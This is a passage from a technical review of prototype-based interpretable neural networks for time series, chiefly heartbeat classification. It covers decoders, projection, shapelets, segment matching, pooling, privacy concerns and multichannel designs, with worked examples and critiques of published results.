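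Even the gain on ECGs is weak evidence. Gee and colleagues took their diversity scores from the point in training when test accuracy was highest. If the accuracies come from the same point, the test data helped select the model, and all the figures are somewhat too high. Gee and colleagues also don't say whether traces from the same infant appeared in both the training and test data.

Two of the prototypes represented moderate or severe bradycardia. In one, the gaps between beats grew gradually longer, and in the other, a single long gap appeared suddenly. The labels did not distinguish these patterns, so the network had learned a subdivision that a cardiologist might want to know about.

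Gee and colleagues also noticed that where classes overlap, prototypes turn into what they call archetypes, which are extreme cases near the convex hull of the data (the boundary a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points). The heart-rate classes overlap because a trace at 81 beats a minute counts as mild bradycardia and one at 79 as moderate, though the two look almost identical. A prototype with a very slow heart rate is a clear example of severe bradycardia but is little help with traces near the threshold. Gee and colleagues argue that more diverse prototypes cover these difficult regions better.

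A diversity penalty would not obviously have this effect, because the easiest way to move points apart is to push them outwards, towards the edges where archetypes already are. Only the clustering and evidence terms limit this. When the penalty's weight was above 10,000, the prototypes began to bunch together again. The evidence for archetypes comes mainly from t-SNE plots, which flatten the latent space into two or three dimensions. These plots preserve neighbourhoods but not overall shape, so a point on the edge of the plot may not be on the edge of the latent space.

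Whether an extreme prototype is a bad one depends on what people want it for. A medical student may learn most from a textbook case, while a cardiologist checking a borderline trace may prefer to see another borderline trace. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for prototype explanations, mainly for time series. They assume that prototypes should represent the whole dataset, so they exclude methods that deliberately place prototypes near the boundary between classes.

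### Drawing a prototype with a decoder

Even a prototype in an ideal position has to be turned into something a person can read. Li and Gee, with their colleagues, trained their decoder g together with the encoder to reproduce the inputs:

Reconstruction = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

This term trains the decoder only on vectors of real inputs. A prototype is usually not one of these vectors, so the decoder has to extrapolate to draw it. The evidence term matters because it keeps the prototype close to them. The pictures also lose detail. Li and colleagues found that their car prototypes all had the same average colour and their clothing prototypes lacked stripes and collars. They took this as a sign that the network had learned to ignore such details. For heartbeats, a similar loss of detail could smooth away a small P wave, and a cardiologist would not know whether the network ignored P waves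 or the decoder failed to draw them.

Gee and colleagues found that the drawings were almost perfect with only a few prototypes, but that using many raised accuracy and made the drawings noisy. They attributed this to the many competing terms in the loss.

A prototype's decoded image can mislead, because it may clearly show one class while the prototype's weights favour another. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a four-prototype network that separated handwritten zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. The decoder drew one prototype as a clear zero, but when the researchers converted that prototype's weights into shares for the two classes, 66% went to "others". The 12 test images closest to the prototype were all zeros, and the network labelled every one correctly.

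The network could do this because, like Li and colleagues' original, it multiplies its weights by distances instead of similarities. A prototype very close to the input has a distance near zero and adds almost nothing to either class, so the other three prototypes decided the label. A person who saw only the picture of the matching zero would have a convincing explanation that had little to do with the calculation. Li and colleagues reported a milder case in 2017. One of their prototypes looked like a 2 but was most strongly linked to 7 and 8. They pointed out that it resembles a 7 when its tail is covered.

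A second experiment in the 2025 paper raises a more serious problem for decoders. The researchers gave a network random prototypes and froze them, so that training could change only the encoder, the decoder and the last layer. The network was about as accurate as before, and the random prototypes decoded into sharp digits, because training had fitted the other parts to the fixed prototypes. A sharp picture therefore shows that the decoder works, but not that the prototype's position was learned from the data.

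### Replacing a prototype with a real recording

Projection removes the need for a decoder. In ProSeNet, the formula is:

pⱼ ← the vector e that minimises ‖e − pⱼ‖, among the encodings of all training examples

Projection ties each prototype to a real recording, so a cardiologist sees a heartbeat that a patient actually had. Ming and colleagues chose projection because training a second network to decode sequences takes a lot of computation and may produce meaningless ones. Unlike ProtoPNet, ProSeNet searches all classes for the match, so a prototype with a large weight for "early" could in principle be projected onto a normal beat.

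Projection periodically interrupts training. ProSeNet projects its prototypes after every four passes through the training data, which takes less computation than projecting more often and lets the prototypes move freely in between. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) also projects every few cycles and lets the user set the interval. The last projection has to come after the last change to the encoder. Otherwise the recording's vector will have moved away from the prototype, and a plot of the recording will no longer show what the network compares with the input.

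Chen and colleagues organised training into three stages, which they could repeat:

1. Train the encoder and the prototypes while the last layer's weights stay fixed.
2. Project every prototype onto the nearest training patch of its class.
3. Refit the last layer's weights while everything else stays fixed.

The third stage is necessary because projection changes the similarity scores. In the earlier heartbeat example, if projection moves the normal prototype so that its squared distance from the new trace rises from 0.1 to 0.4, its similarity drops from 0.905 to 0.670, its contribution from 1.81 to 1.34, and the probability of "normal" from 0.65 to 0.53. Refitting the weights can compensate for this, and because the prototypes and the encoder stay fixed, each prototype still matches its recording exactly. Fitting only the weights is also a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a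 minimum that isn't the best one. In ProtoPNet, this stage also shrinks the negative weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it isn't a woodpecker".

Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged under certain conditions. Their theorem limits how far the prototypes may move, based on a number δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.21, for example, a prototype of the correct class may move by up to 10% of its distance to the nearest patch of the image. Within these limits, the correct class's score can fall, and any other class's score can rise, by at most m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per class. The prediction therefore stays the same if the scores of the top two classes are at least twice this amount apart.

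The guarantee applies only to images whose top two scores are far apart. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, so with ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per class, those scores must differ by more than 13.9, however little the prototypes move. Many images will not meet this condition, and the only way to find out how projection affects them is to measure accuracy before and after it.

The procedure has hardly changed since, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same sequence of projection and refitting. Song and colleagues mainly change how training begins. They first learn 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled ECGs by training the network to give similar scores to different recordings of the same patient. They then match prototypes to diagnoses and project each one onto a recording with the same diagnosis. They also simplify the last step by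 fitting an ordinary logistic regression to the similarity scores.

Seven final-year medical students rated 91.4% of these prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, against 66.4% for prototypes trained with labels from the start. However, the network trained with labels was more accurate on this dataset. The study was small, with 20 test cases that both networks had classified correctly, but it suggests that training for accuracy can favour recordings that help the classifier but look odd to a doctor, even when projection ensures that every prototype is a real recording.

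### Shortening the prototypes

A real example contains irrelevant parts as well as the part that matters. ProSeNet can therefore project a prototype onto a subsequence, which is what remains of a training sequence after deleting some of its events. A sequence of T events has 2ᵀ subsequences, or about 34 million for a review of 25 words, so checking them all is impossible. Ming and colleagues used beam search, which follows only a few promising candidates:

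1. Find the three training sequences closest to the prototype.
2. Make every version of them that has one event fewer.
3. Keep the three versions whose vectors are closest to the prototype, and repeat from step 2.
4. At the end, choose the best subsequence found.

The search reduces the computation for each training sequence from the order of 2ᵀ to 3T², or 1,875 for 25 words. It may miss the best subsequence, because a deletion that looks bad at first might have led to a better result. The published formula has no term that rewards shorter subsequences, but the text beside it defines a symbol for length, so the program presumably included such a term.

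Shortening the prototypes reduced their average length from 20.1 to 15.1 words on restaurant reviews and from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids on proteins, with no significant change in accuracy. In one complaint, it kept "pizza is good but", "slow" and "not", and dropped "order again" and "delivery". The shortened version is easier to scan, but it is no longer the text a reviewer wrote, so the prototype loses part of the link to a real case that projection was meant to provide.

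Ming and colleagues did not shorten their ECG sequences. Deleting measurements would keep the rest in order, as deleting words does, but would change the timing. The ECGs had 125 measurements a second, so removing 25 from a pause would make it 0.2 seconds shorter and could make an abnormal rhythm look normal. Selecting an unbroken segment makes more sense for such signals.

### Reconstructing sleep patterns

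*Prototype-based sleep micro-structure learning for explainable and robust multimodal recognition* (Gagliardi, García Ciudad and colleagues, 2026) presents ProtoSleepNet, a network that identifies sleep stages from brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. It was trained and tested on more than 10,000 recordings, and it uses neither a trained decoder nor projection. The network encodes each 30-second window as a vector and replaces that vector with the most similar prototype. The later layers receive only the sequence of prototypes, so swapping two windows with the same prototype would not change their output. With 15 prototypes, ProtoSleepNet was as accurate as SeqSleepNet, the standard model it builds on, and it performed best with 65.

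Gagliardi and colleagues compared three ways to show what a prototype means. The first takes the real windows nearest to the prototype. The second starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step until its encoding is as similar as possible to the prototype. The third adjusts real windows in the same way.

| Starting point | Match to the prototype | Resemblance to real signals | Consistency between datasets |
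|---|---|---|---|
| Real windows, unchanged | Lower | Guaranteed | Lower |
| Random noise, adjusted | Higher | Often poor | Highest |
| Real windows, adjusted | Higher | Better than from noise | Lower than from noise |

They consider the unchanged real windows the least useful, because these do well on only one of the three measures. That judgement is open to question. The adjusted signals match the prototype better because the adjustment maximises that match. A near-perfect match from a signal that no sleeper could produce is as much evidence of a weakness in the encoder as of what the prototype means. Projection would also remove the first method's main disadvantage, because a projected prototype is identical to the encoding of a real window.

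Gagliardi and colleagues then turn the reconstructions into written rules. For each prototype, they take 256 reconstructions and replace one feature at a time, such as slow brain waves or muscle tone, with its average value. If this lowers the similarity to the prototype by more than 0.05, they add the feature to the rule, with an arrow showing whether it is higher or lower than usual. Two prototypes for deep sleep depend mainly on strong delta waves, the slow waves that human scorers also use to recognise this stage. The prototypes for waking combine fast brain waves with high muscle tone.

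These rules are much easier to read than a vector, and it is encouraging that they match the scoring manual. But they are post-hoc explanations, even though the network's use of prototypes is built in. The network never uses a rule about delta waves to classify a window, and a different set of reconstructions could produce a different rule.

### Privacy

Projection lets everyone who uses the model see some of the patients' data, a problem that a decoder may avoid. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls explanations that display influential training examples "a direct breach of privacy of the training data". *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, warns that such explanations make it easy to find out whether someone's data were in the training set, and describes algorithms that rebuild part of the set by repeatedly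 requesting explanations.

Both works discuss systems that search the whole training set for examples to show. A prototype network reveals less, because it always shows the same few examples. ProSeNet's heartbeat model can show only 23 beats, all from a database that was already public. If the dataset were private, only the few people whose recordings supplied the prototypes would be at risk. Anyone with another copy of such a recording could match it to the unnamed heartbeat and learn that the patient was in the study, and perhaps the diagnosis.

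The privacy risk grows with the number of recordings shown. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) trains a prototype network to detect signs of epilepsy, then replaces the learned prototypes with every example in the training set. This gives doctors closer matches, but the hospital has to keep all the training patients' recordings in the model. A prototype drawn by a decoder is safer only to the extent that it differs from a real recording, and the evidence term is meant to reduce that difference.

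A hospital could limit the problem by having the projection step search only recordings that patients have agreed to let others see. It would still train the encoder on all the training data. But the nearest permitted recording might be further from the learned prototype, so the hospital would have to check how much accuracy the model lost.

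## How a prototype is matched to a segment of the input

A whole-sequence model such as ProSeNet can show a cardiologist an earlier heartbeat that resembles the new one, but not which part of the new trace the resemblance depends on. A model that compares prototypes with segments can show where in the trace the match occurs. This method is older than prototype networks, and its simplest form uses shapelets, which are short patterns that a program compares directly with the signal, without an encoder.

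### Sliding a pattern along a series

To look for a pattern of w steps in a series of T steps, a program lays the pattern over the first w measurements, adds up the squared differences, moves the pattern one step along and repeats. This gives T − w + 1 distances. For the pattern (1, 3, 1) and the series (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0), there are five:

| Window | Values in the series | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
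| Steps 1–3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 + 9 + 0 = 10 |
| Steps 2–4 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |
| Steps 3–5 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Steps 4–6 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |
| Steps 5–7 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 + 9 + 1 = 10 |

The program uses the smallest distance, 1, to measure how well the series matches the pattern. This distance came from the third window, so the program can also draw the pattern over steps 3 to 5.

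*Time Series Shapelets* (Ye and Keogh, 2009) introduced the method using leaves from two plants that people often confuse, stinging nettle and false nettle. Ye and Keogh turned the outline of each leaf into a series. Comparing whole outlines worked little better than guessing, because insect bites and differences in stem length changed the outlines more than the species did. A short stretch near the stem was enough to separate the plants, because the stem meets the leaf at almost a right angle in stinging nettle and at a much shallower angle in false nettle. The finished classifier labels a leaf as false nettle if its outline contains a stretch within a distance of 5.1 from the shapelet, and as stinging nettle otherwise.

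Ye and Keogh found their shapelet by searching:

1. Take every segment of every allowed length in the training data as a candidate.
2. Find the smallest distance from the candidate to each training series, and sort the series by this distance.
3. Try a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring distances, and note the highest information gain.
4. After testing all the candidates, keep the one with the highest gain.

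Information gain measures how well a cut-off separates the classes. It is the entropy before the cut, −p log p − q log q, where p and q are the shares of the two classes, minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by group size. With four early beats, four normal ones and base-2 logarithms, the entropy before the cut is 1. A cut-off that separates the classes perfectly leaves no entropy, so the gain is 1. If one normal beat falls in the group with the four early ones, the gain is 0.55.

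For 200 series of 275 steps each, the search has 7,480,200 candidates, and Ye and Keogh estimated that testing them all would take about three days. They found a shortcut that gives the same result and can skip more than 99.9% of the calculations.

A shapelet found this way is a piece of a real recording, like a projected prototype. But the search scores candidates only by how well they separate the classes, so a quirk of one patient's recordings could score as well as the wide spike.

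### Learning the pattern

In 2014, Josif Grabocka and colleagues replaced the search with training. *Learning Time-Series Shapelets* treats the values of each pattern as parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent, together with the weights of a logistic regression. The method did significantly better than 13 others across 28 datasets.

Training can also move a pattern away from the data. Suppose (1, 3, 1) counts as evidence for "early", and the series in the table is an early beat. Training then pulls the pattern towards the best window, which moves the pattern's middle value from 3 towards 2. If the series is instead a normal beat, training pushes the pattern away from the window, so the middle value rises above 3. After many such pushes, the pattern may separate the classes well without resembling any recording.

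Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization*, found that this often happens. When a program draws such a shapelet over a trace, the two lines don't coincide, and it is hard to tell which feature of the trace mattered. Their remedy is to train a second network, the discriminator, alongside the classifier. Each round of training has three steps:

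1. Adjust the classifier, including its shapelets, to label the training series correctly.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish shapelets from real training segments.
3. Adjust the shapelets to make the discriminator's task harder.

Across 85 datasets, this method averaged 76% accuracy and Grabocka's averaged 77%, which Wang and colleagues consider comparable. However, their network averaged 80% without the discriminator, so making the shapelets realistic seems to have lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose from 89% to 92% on ECG200, a small set of heartbeats, but fell from 77% to 40% on Adiac, which has 37 classes.

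The evidence that the shapelets became more realistic is a set of plots, which look convincing. But a shapelet can look like a real segment without matching any particular one, whereas projection ties a prototype to a single recording.

Their classifier also measures a match differently. Like most convolutional networks, it multiplies the pattern and the window step by step and adds up the products, so a higher score counts as a better match. In the example, the third window still has the highest score, 8. But a flat stretch of (3, 3, 3) would score 15, more than the 11 for an exact copy of the pattern, so a high score can come from large values as well as from the right shape.

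### Shapelets with a deep network in reserve

InterpGN is a recent shapelet model that goes back to distances. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks*, give each shapelet a score between 0 and 1:

score = maxₜ exp(−(ε·dₜ)²)

Here dₜ is the distance between the shapelet and the window that starts at step t, and ε controls how quickly the score falls. In the earlier example, the best distance is 1, so the score is 0.37 with ε = 1 and practically zero with ε = 5. A larger ε forces training to bring the shapelets close to real segments. Wen and colleagues found that this made the shapelets more realistic, but accuracy fell significantly once ε reached 5.

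For each class, the model multiplies these scores by weights, which may be negative, and adds up the results. In one heartbeat dataset, a downward trend counts towards ischaemia (a poor blood supply to the heart) and against a normal beat, while an upward trend does the opposite.

Because shapelets cannot capture every useful feature, InterpGN adds an ordinary deep network and decides how much to rely on it by calculating a gate value:

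η = (C·Σ p_c² − 1) / (C − 1)

C is the number of classes, and the p_c are the class probabilities from the shapelets alone. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give a gate value η of 0.91, and 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13 give 0.23. The model weights the shapelets' class scores by η and the deep network's by 1 − η. If η is above a chosen threshold, the model uses only the shapelets' scores. On 30 multivariate datasets, the shapelets alone averaged 72.6% accuracy, the deep network alone 74.6%, and the combination 76.0%.

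The gate value measures how much of a prediction the shapelets explain. At a gate value of 0.23, 77% of the weight goes to the deep network, which is a black box. In one dataset that Wen and colleagues plotted, the cases with low gate values lay mostly on the boundaries between classes. For heartbeats, these borderline cases are probably the ones a cardiologist would most want explained.

Even when the shapelets alone make the prediction, a short list of them can be a poor summary. In *INSHAPE*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2026) tested the shapelet part of InterpGN on 128 univariate datasets. Its accuracy averaged 73.8% with all its shapelets, but 42.2% with only the three that had the largest weights. The full set covered 98% of each series, and more than one shapelet covered nearly all of that portion. A plot of three matches would therefore leave out much of what the model uses. The test may exaggerate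 the problem, because Lee and colleagues ranked the shapelets by their weights in the classifier, not by their contributions to each prediction.

### The same search in latent space

Ni, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Sequence Model by Learning Local Prototypes with Adaptation Regularization*, moved the sliding comparison into latent space. Their network, SCNpro, classifies a series as follows:

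1. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters, each w steps wide, along the series. Each filter produces one number per window, so 50 filters turn the window starting at step t into a vector zₜ of 50 numbers.
2. The network compares each prototype pⱼ with every window, using ProSeNet's formula: sⱼₜ = exp(−‖pⱼ − zₜ‖²).
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity, sⱼ = maxₜ sⱼₜ.
4. It turns these similarities into class probabilities in the same way as ProSeNet.

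Keeping the highest similarity is the same operation as keeping a shapelet's smallest distance. If a prototype's similarities to five windows are 0.02, 0.10, 0.91, 0.15 and 0.03, its score is 0.91 and it matches the third window.

An ordinary convolutional network often takes maxima too, but separately for each filter, so its 50 numbers may come from 50 different windows and not describe any one segment. SCNpro keeps each window's vector intact until after the comparison. ProtoTSNet and ProtoECGNet later used similar comparisons on signals with many channels.

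When a prototype is matched in latent space, the encoder can learn to ignore differences that don't matter, such as a slow drift in the baseline, whereas a shapelet's distance includes every difference. The disadvantage is that readers can't check a latent similarity of 0.91 by measuring the plot, which they can do with a shapelet's distance.

In a recurrent network such as ProSeNet, the hidden state after step 100 depends on all 100 measurements so far. If the network is bidirectional, it also depends on every later measurement. No hidden state represents only a single window, so comparing a prototype with each one would not isolate a segment.

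Shortening the prototypes doesn't solve this problem. When Ni and colleagues ran ProSeNet's beam search on ECGs, it mostly trimmed the edges, and the prototypes still contained on average 78% of the original signal on the MIT-BIH database and 87% on the PTB database. Even a much shorter prototype would show only which part of the old recording mattered, because ProSeNet still compares it with a vector for the entire new recording.

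### From the best window back to the trace

Marking a match on the trace requires the segment's start and length. The position of the maximum gives the start, and the length is that of the receptive field, the stretch of input that can influence one latent vector.

With one convolutional layer of width w, the receptive field is w steps. A second layer combines w neighbouring vectors from the first. Their windows start one step apart, so together they cover w − 1 more steps. Each further layer adds another w − 1, and l layers cover

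l(w − 1) + 1 steps.

Three layers of width 3 therefore cover 3, then 5, then 7 steps. If a prototype's highest similarity is at position 40, the match runs from step 40 to step 46. The designer sets the length of the prototypes by choosing the filter width and the number of layers. At 125 measurements a second, the rate in SCNpro's ECG tests, some possible choices are:

| Layers | Filter width | Receptive field (steps) | Duration (seconds) |
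|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 3 | 101 | 0.81 |

Ni and colleagues used widths of 30 and 50 for ECGs, and 3, 4 and 5 words for reviews. Each width has its own set of prototypes, because vectors from different filters lie in different latent spaces. They consider it an advantage that experts can choose the width based on what they know about the subject. But the width also limits what the network can learn. At 75 beats a minute, one heartbeat takes 0.8 seconds, so a 0.4-second segment can show the wide spike of an early beat but not a full cycle.

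Covering a full cycle with filters of width 3 would take 50 layers. Dilated convolutions, which skip measurements at regular intervals, need far fewer. If the spacing doubles with each layer, l layers of filters of width w have a receptive field of (w − 1)(2ˡ − 1) + 1 steps, so six layers of width 3 cover 127 steps. Ni and colleagues mention dilated convolutions but did not test them.

The simple formula holds only if the filters move one step at a time. If the first of three layers moves two steps at a time, the receptive field grows from 7 steps to 11. SCNpro pads short sequences with zeros at the end, so a match near the end may include values that no electrode recorded. Encoders with other kinds of layers need a separate check of whether the displayed segment contains all the input the model used.

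### Training the segment prototypes

SCNpro's training starts from the idea that the prototypes should be distributed like the segments in the data. Ni and colleagues measure the mismatch with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero only if two distributions are identical:

MMD = (average similarity between segments) − 2 × (average similarity between segments and prototypes) + (average similarity between prototypes)

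Suppose the latent space is a line, with one segment at 0 and another at 4. The similarity is 1 for points in the same place and almost 0 for points 4 apart. With prototypes at 0 and 4, the MMD is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. If both prototypes are at 0, the MMD is 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5, because no prototype represents the segment at 4.

Minimising this quantity directly would pull the prototypes towards all segments, including flat stretches that look the same in every class. Ni and colleagues therefore require only one segment of each series to be close to a prototype of its class. This and similar changes turn the formula into the familiar clustering, evidence and diversity terms, applied to windows. The three terms are thus derived from one formula, but the resulting loss no longer measures whether the distributions match.

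When training is finished, SCNpro projects each prototype onto the nearest segment from its own class, as ProtoPNet does and ProSeNet does not.

Removing the evidence term lowered accuracy on MIT-BIH from 97.4% to 73.3%, because projection moved the prototypes too far. That is worse than labelling every beat "normal", which would be correct for about 83% of the dataset. On ECGs, removing either of the other terms changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Plots of the PTB latent space suggest that many segments lie far from any prototype unless all three terms are used, which would make predictions harder to explain but not less accurate.

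### SCNpro's results in 2021

Ni and colleagues tested SCNpro on two sets of heartbeats. MIT-BIH has about 109,000 in five classes, and PTB has about 14,500 in two classes, normal beats and beats from patients with a heart attack. They used 20 prototypes per class, though accuracy on MIT-BIH levelled off at about ten.

| Model | Accuracy on MIT-BIH (%) | Accuracy on PTB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SCNpro | 97.4 | 96.4 |
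| Plain convolutional network | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| Residual convolutional network | 97.8 | 95.2 |
| ProSeNet | 95.9 | 94.5 |

On MIT-BIH, SCNpro and the plain convolutional network differ by about 20 correctly classified beats in a test set of nearly 22,000, so adding segment prototypes barely reduced accuracy. SCNpro's advantage over ProSeNet is less certain, because Ming and colleagues had reported 97.7% for ProSeNet on the same database, with a different encoder and fewer prototypes. Ni and colleagues split the heartbeats at random, so their results may benefit from recognising patients, and they report only accuracy, which may hide errors on the rare classes.

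For one normal test beat, SCNpro marked three segments, with similarities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.95 to prototypes whose weights for "normal" were 1.17, 1.75 and 2.10. The segments therefore added 1.15, 1.66 and 2.00 to the score. The closest match added the least, so similarity alone would have ranked the segments' importance incorrectly. Ni and colleagues also found that normal and supraventricular early beats had similar overall shapes, but that the prototypes captured a difference at the start of the trace. With whole-sequence prototypes, the cardiologist would have had to find that difference unaided.

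### Selecting parts of the input

Instead of searching for stored patterns, a network can learn which parts of the input to keep. Zhang, Gao and Ma (2022), in *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling*, took this approach with SESM, the Self-Explaining Selective Model:

1. Several selectors, called heads, each produce a row of ones and zeros that marks which elements of the input to keep. For ECGs, each element is the output of a short convolution of width 10.
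2. An encoder turns each head's selection into a vector, without using the elements that the head left out.
3. Another network reads the entire input and gives each selection a non-negative weight.
4. The weighted sum of the vectors goes to a final layer, which predicts the class.

Unlike a sliding window, a head can keep elements that aren't next to each other. For example, it could select a P wave and the spike after it but leave out the flat line between them.

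Zhang and colleagues added three terms to the loss. The locality term penalises heads for keeping too much, because in early experiments some heads occasionally kept the whole sequence and others kept nothing. The stability term encourages each head to select parts with similar vectors from different inputs, so that it specialises in one kind of pattern. The diversity term penalises heads that make the same selection:

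Diversity = Σ max(0, 2 − ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²), summed over all pairs of heads

Here sᵢ is a head's row of ones and zeros. The squared distance between two such rows is the number of positions where they differ. Two heads that differ in only two positions are not penalized, so the term prevents near-identical selections but still allows a lot of overlap.

On MIT-BIH, SESM with eight heads reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for a convolutional network and 97.8% for Zhang and colleagues' reproduction of ProSeNet. Its average recall was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the convolutional network and 84.4% for the ProSeNet reproduction.

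SESM is only loosely a form of case-based reasoning, because it does not compare the input with any stored case when it makes a prediction. To find out what a head has learned, a person looks at the parts it selects from various training recordings. Zhang and colleagues point out that the selection doesn't require stored patient data, which may help with privacy, but explaining a head this way still requires example recordings. A network that reads the whole trace sets the weights, so a cardiologist can see that one part counted three times as much as another but can't see why.

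INSHAPE, the 2026 model from Lee and colleagues, also selects parts of the input. An algorithm divides the series wherever its statistical behaviour changes, and a selector then keeps or drops each segment. The classifier receives the series with zeros in place of the dropped segments, so the rest stay in their original positions. On the 128 univariate datasets, INSHAPE kept an average of 2.4 segments, covering about half of each series, and reached 84% accuracy, roughly ten percentage points more than InterpGN's shapelets alone.

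INSHAPE shows which segments the classifier received but not how it used them, because the classifier is an ordinary deep network. Lee and colleagues grouped these segments after training to find typical patterns. When they replaced each segment with the nearest typical pattern, accuracy on 18 datasets fell from about 87% to 81%. The typical patterns therefore capture much of what the classifier uses, but not all of it.

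### What the maximum leaves out

Taking the maximum reduces all of a prototype's matches to one number. The series (1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1) contains the same peak twice, but its smallest distance from the pattern (1, 3, 1) is 1, just as it would be with one peak. Wen and colleagues added a deep network partly because their shapelets don't capture the number and timing of matches.

This loss matters a great deal for the heartbeat task. Suppose a network has one prototype for a P wave and one for a normal spike. A normal trace with three beats contains three P waves and three spikes. If the second spike is missing, each prototype still closely matches some segment of the trace, so the two traces get almost the same scores, although one shows an arrhythmia. The network also cannot detect whether the interval between P wave and spike lengthens from beat to beat.

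A longer prototype can solve part of the problem because the order within a segment still matters. In one restaurant review, SCNpro matched "was nice but the" to the prototype "good. but the", which has a weight of 0.90 for "negative". The words "good" and "but" would mean little separately. Similarly, a prototype showing a P wave followed by a long flat line could detect a missed beat if the receptive field is long enough to contain both.

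Marking the matches on a plot can hide this limitation, because the plot shows positions that don't affect the class scores. A cardiologist who sees a P wave marked just before a spike may assume that the network used their order, but the scores would have been the same if the best matches had come from opposite ends of the trace.

Top-k pooling averages the k highest similarities instead of keeping only the highest. With k = 2 and the exponential score, the series with one peak gets 0.19 and the series with two gets 0.37, so the network can distinguish them. In a smooth signal, however, the second-best window is often the best one shifted by a single step. Counting separate occurrences therefore requires excluding overlapping windows, and even then the average contains no information about their order.

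*SEA-Net* (2026) uses top-k pooling in a small classifier without prototypes. The classifier has about a seventh as many parameters as an earlier model, MILLET, but reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with MILLET's 88.8%. It was also better at identifying the important time points, scoring 0.750 against 0.681 on a scale where 1 is best. The two models also have different encoders, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pooling.

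### Restoring the order

Hong, Wang and Baek (2023), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories*, preserve order by keeping a match for every segment. Their network, ProtoryNet, classifies reviews and treats each sentence as a segment. It compares each sentence with all the prototypes, keeps the similarity to the closest one and sets the others to zero. An LSTM then processes the results in order. A four-sentence review becomes a sequence of four prototypes, which Hong and colleagues call a trajectory. Unlike SCNpro, which finds the best segment for each prototype, ProtoryNet passes repeated matches and their order to the next layer.

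Gradient descent cannot handle an abrupt choice of the single best prototype. Hong and colleagues approximate this choice by multiplying the similarities by a million or more and applying softmax, which gives the highest a weight of nearly 1 and the others nearly 0. Keeping one prototype per sentence instead of all of them lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Of 200 prototypes trained on Amazon reviews, 92 were never the best match for any sentence in the validation set. After removing rarely used prototypes and retraining the later layers, Hong and colleagues needed only 7 to 23 prototypes per dataset to match the original accuracy.

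Across six sets of reviews, ProtoryNet averaged 92.7% accuracy and ProSeNet 88.4%. Order is probably not the main reason for the difference, because ProtoryNet's average fell to 88.3% when Hong and colleagues kept its large pretrained sentence encoder fixed during training. On reviews longer than 25 words, though, even this version beat ProSeNet on five of the six datasets, which fits the idea that one prototype cannot represent a long and varied text.

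Restoring the order of the prototypes makes the explanation less complete. In SCNpro, a reader can multiply each similarity by its weight and add up the results. In ProtoryNet, the reader can see the sequence of prototypes but not how the LSTM turned it into a label. Hong and colleagues give each prototype a sentiment score by running it through the network alone, but the same sentence may have a different effect in the middle of a review.

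Hong and colleagues tested ProtoryNet only on text, where punctuation marks the segments. For an ECG, a program would have to detect the beats first or cut the trace into windows of fixed length, as ProtoSleepNet does. With windows of 0.2 seconds, a missed beat would appear as a P wave followed by several flat-line prototypes, so the sequence would preserve the length of the pause as well as the order of events. But a spike split between two windows might not match any prototype well.

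## Signals with many channels and several labels

A standard hospital ECG has twelve channels, called leads, which record the heart's voltage from different angles. If SCNpro matched a prototype to 0.4 seconds of such a recording, the marked stretch would cover all twelve leads, and a cardiologist would not know which of them produced the match. This matters because a raised line suggests damage to the front of the heart if it appears in the leads over that area, and damage elsewhere if it appears in other leads.

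One recording may also need several labels, since a patient can have an irregular rhythm and signs of a heart attack in the same ten seconds. A network can give each diagnosis its own sigmoid, as ProSeNet did for car faults, but the training terms must also change. A term that pushes a recording away from the prototypes of every class but one is unsuitable if the recording belongs to three classes.

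### Prototypes for each channel, then for combinations

The most direct way to find out which channel mattered is to keep the channels apart. Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl (2021), in *Multi-Modal Prototype Learning for Interpretable Multivariable Time Series Classification*, built a network with two levels of prototypes:

1. Each channel has its own LSTM encoder, which turns that channel's series into a vector.
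2. The network compares this vector with a few prototypes for the same channel. The similarity is 1 divided by the distance.
3. It joins the similarities from all channels into one list.
4. It compares the list with a second set of prototypes, each of which stands for a typical combination of similarities, and a small network with softmax turns the results into class probabilities.

For heartbeats, a second-level prototype for "early" might combine high similarity to a wide spike in one channel with high similarity to an upside-down wave in another.

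Training both levels together gave poor results, so Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl trained them one after the other. They first trained each encoder to place series of the same class close together and series of different classes far apart. Next, they trained the single-channel prototypes, using a temporary output layer that took input from all the channels. Finally, they froze everything trained so far and trained the second level.

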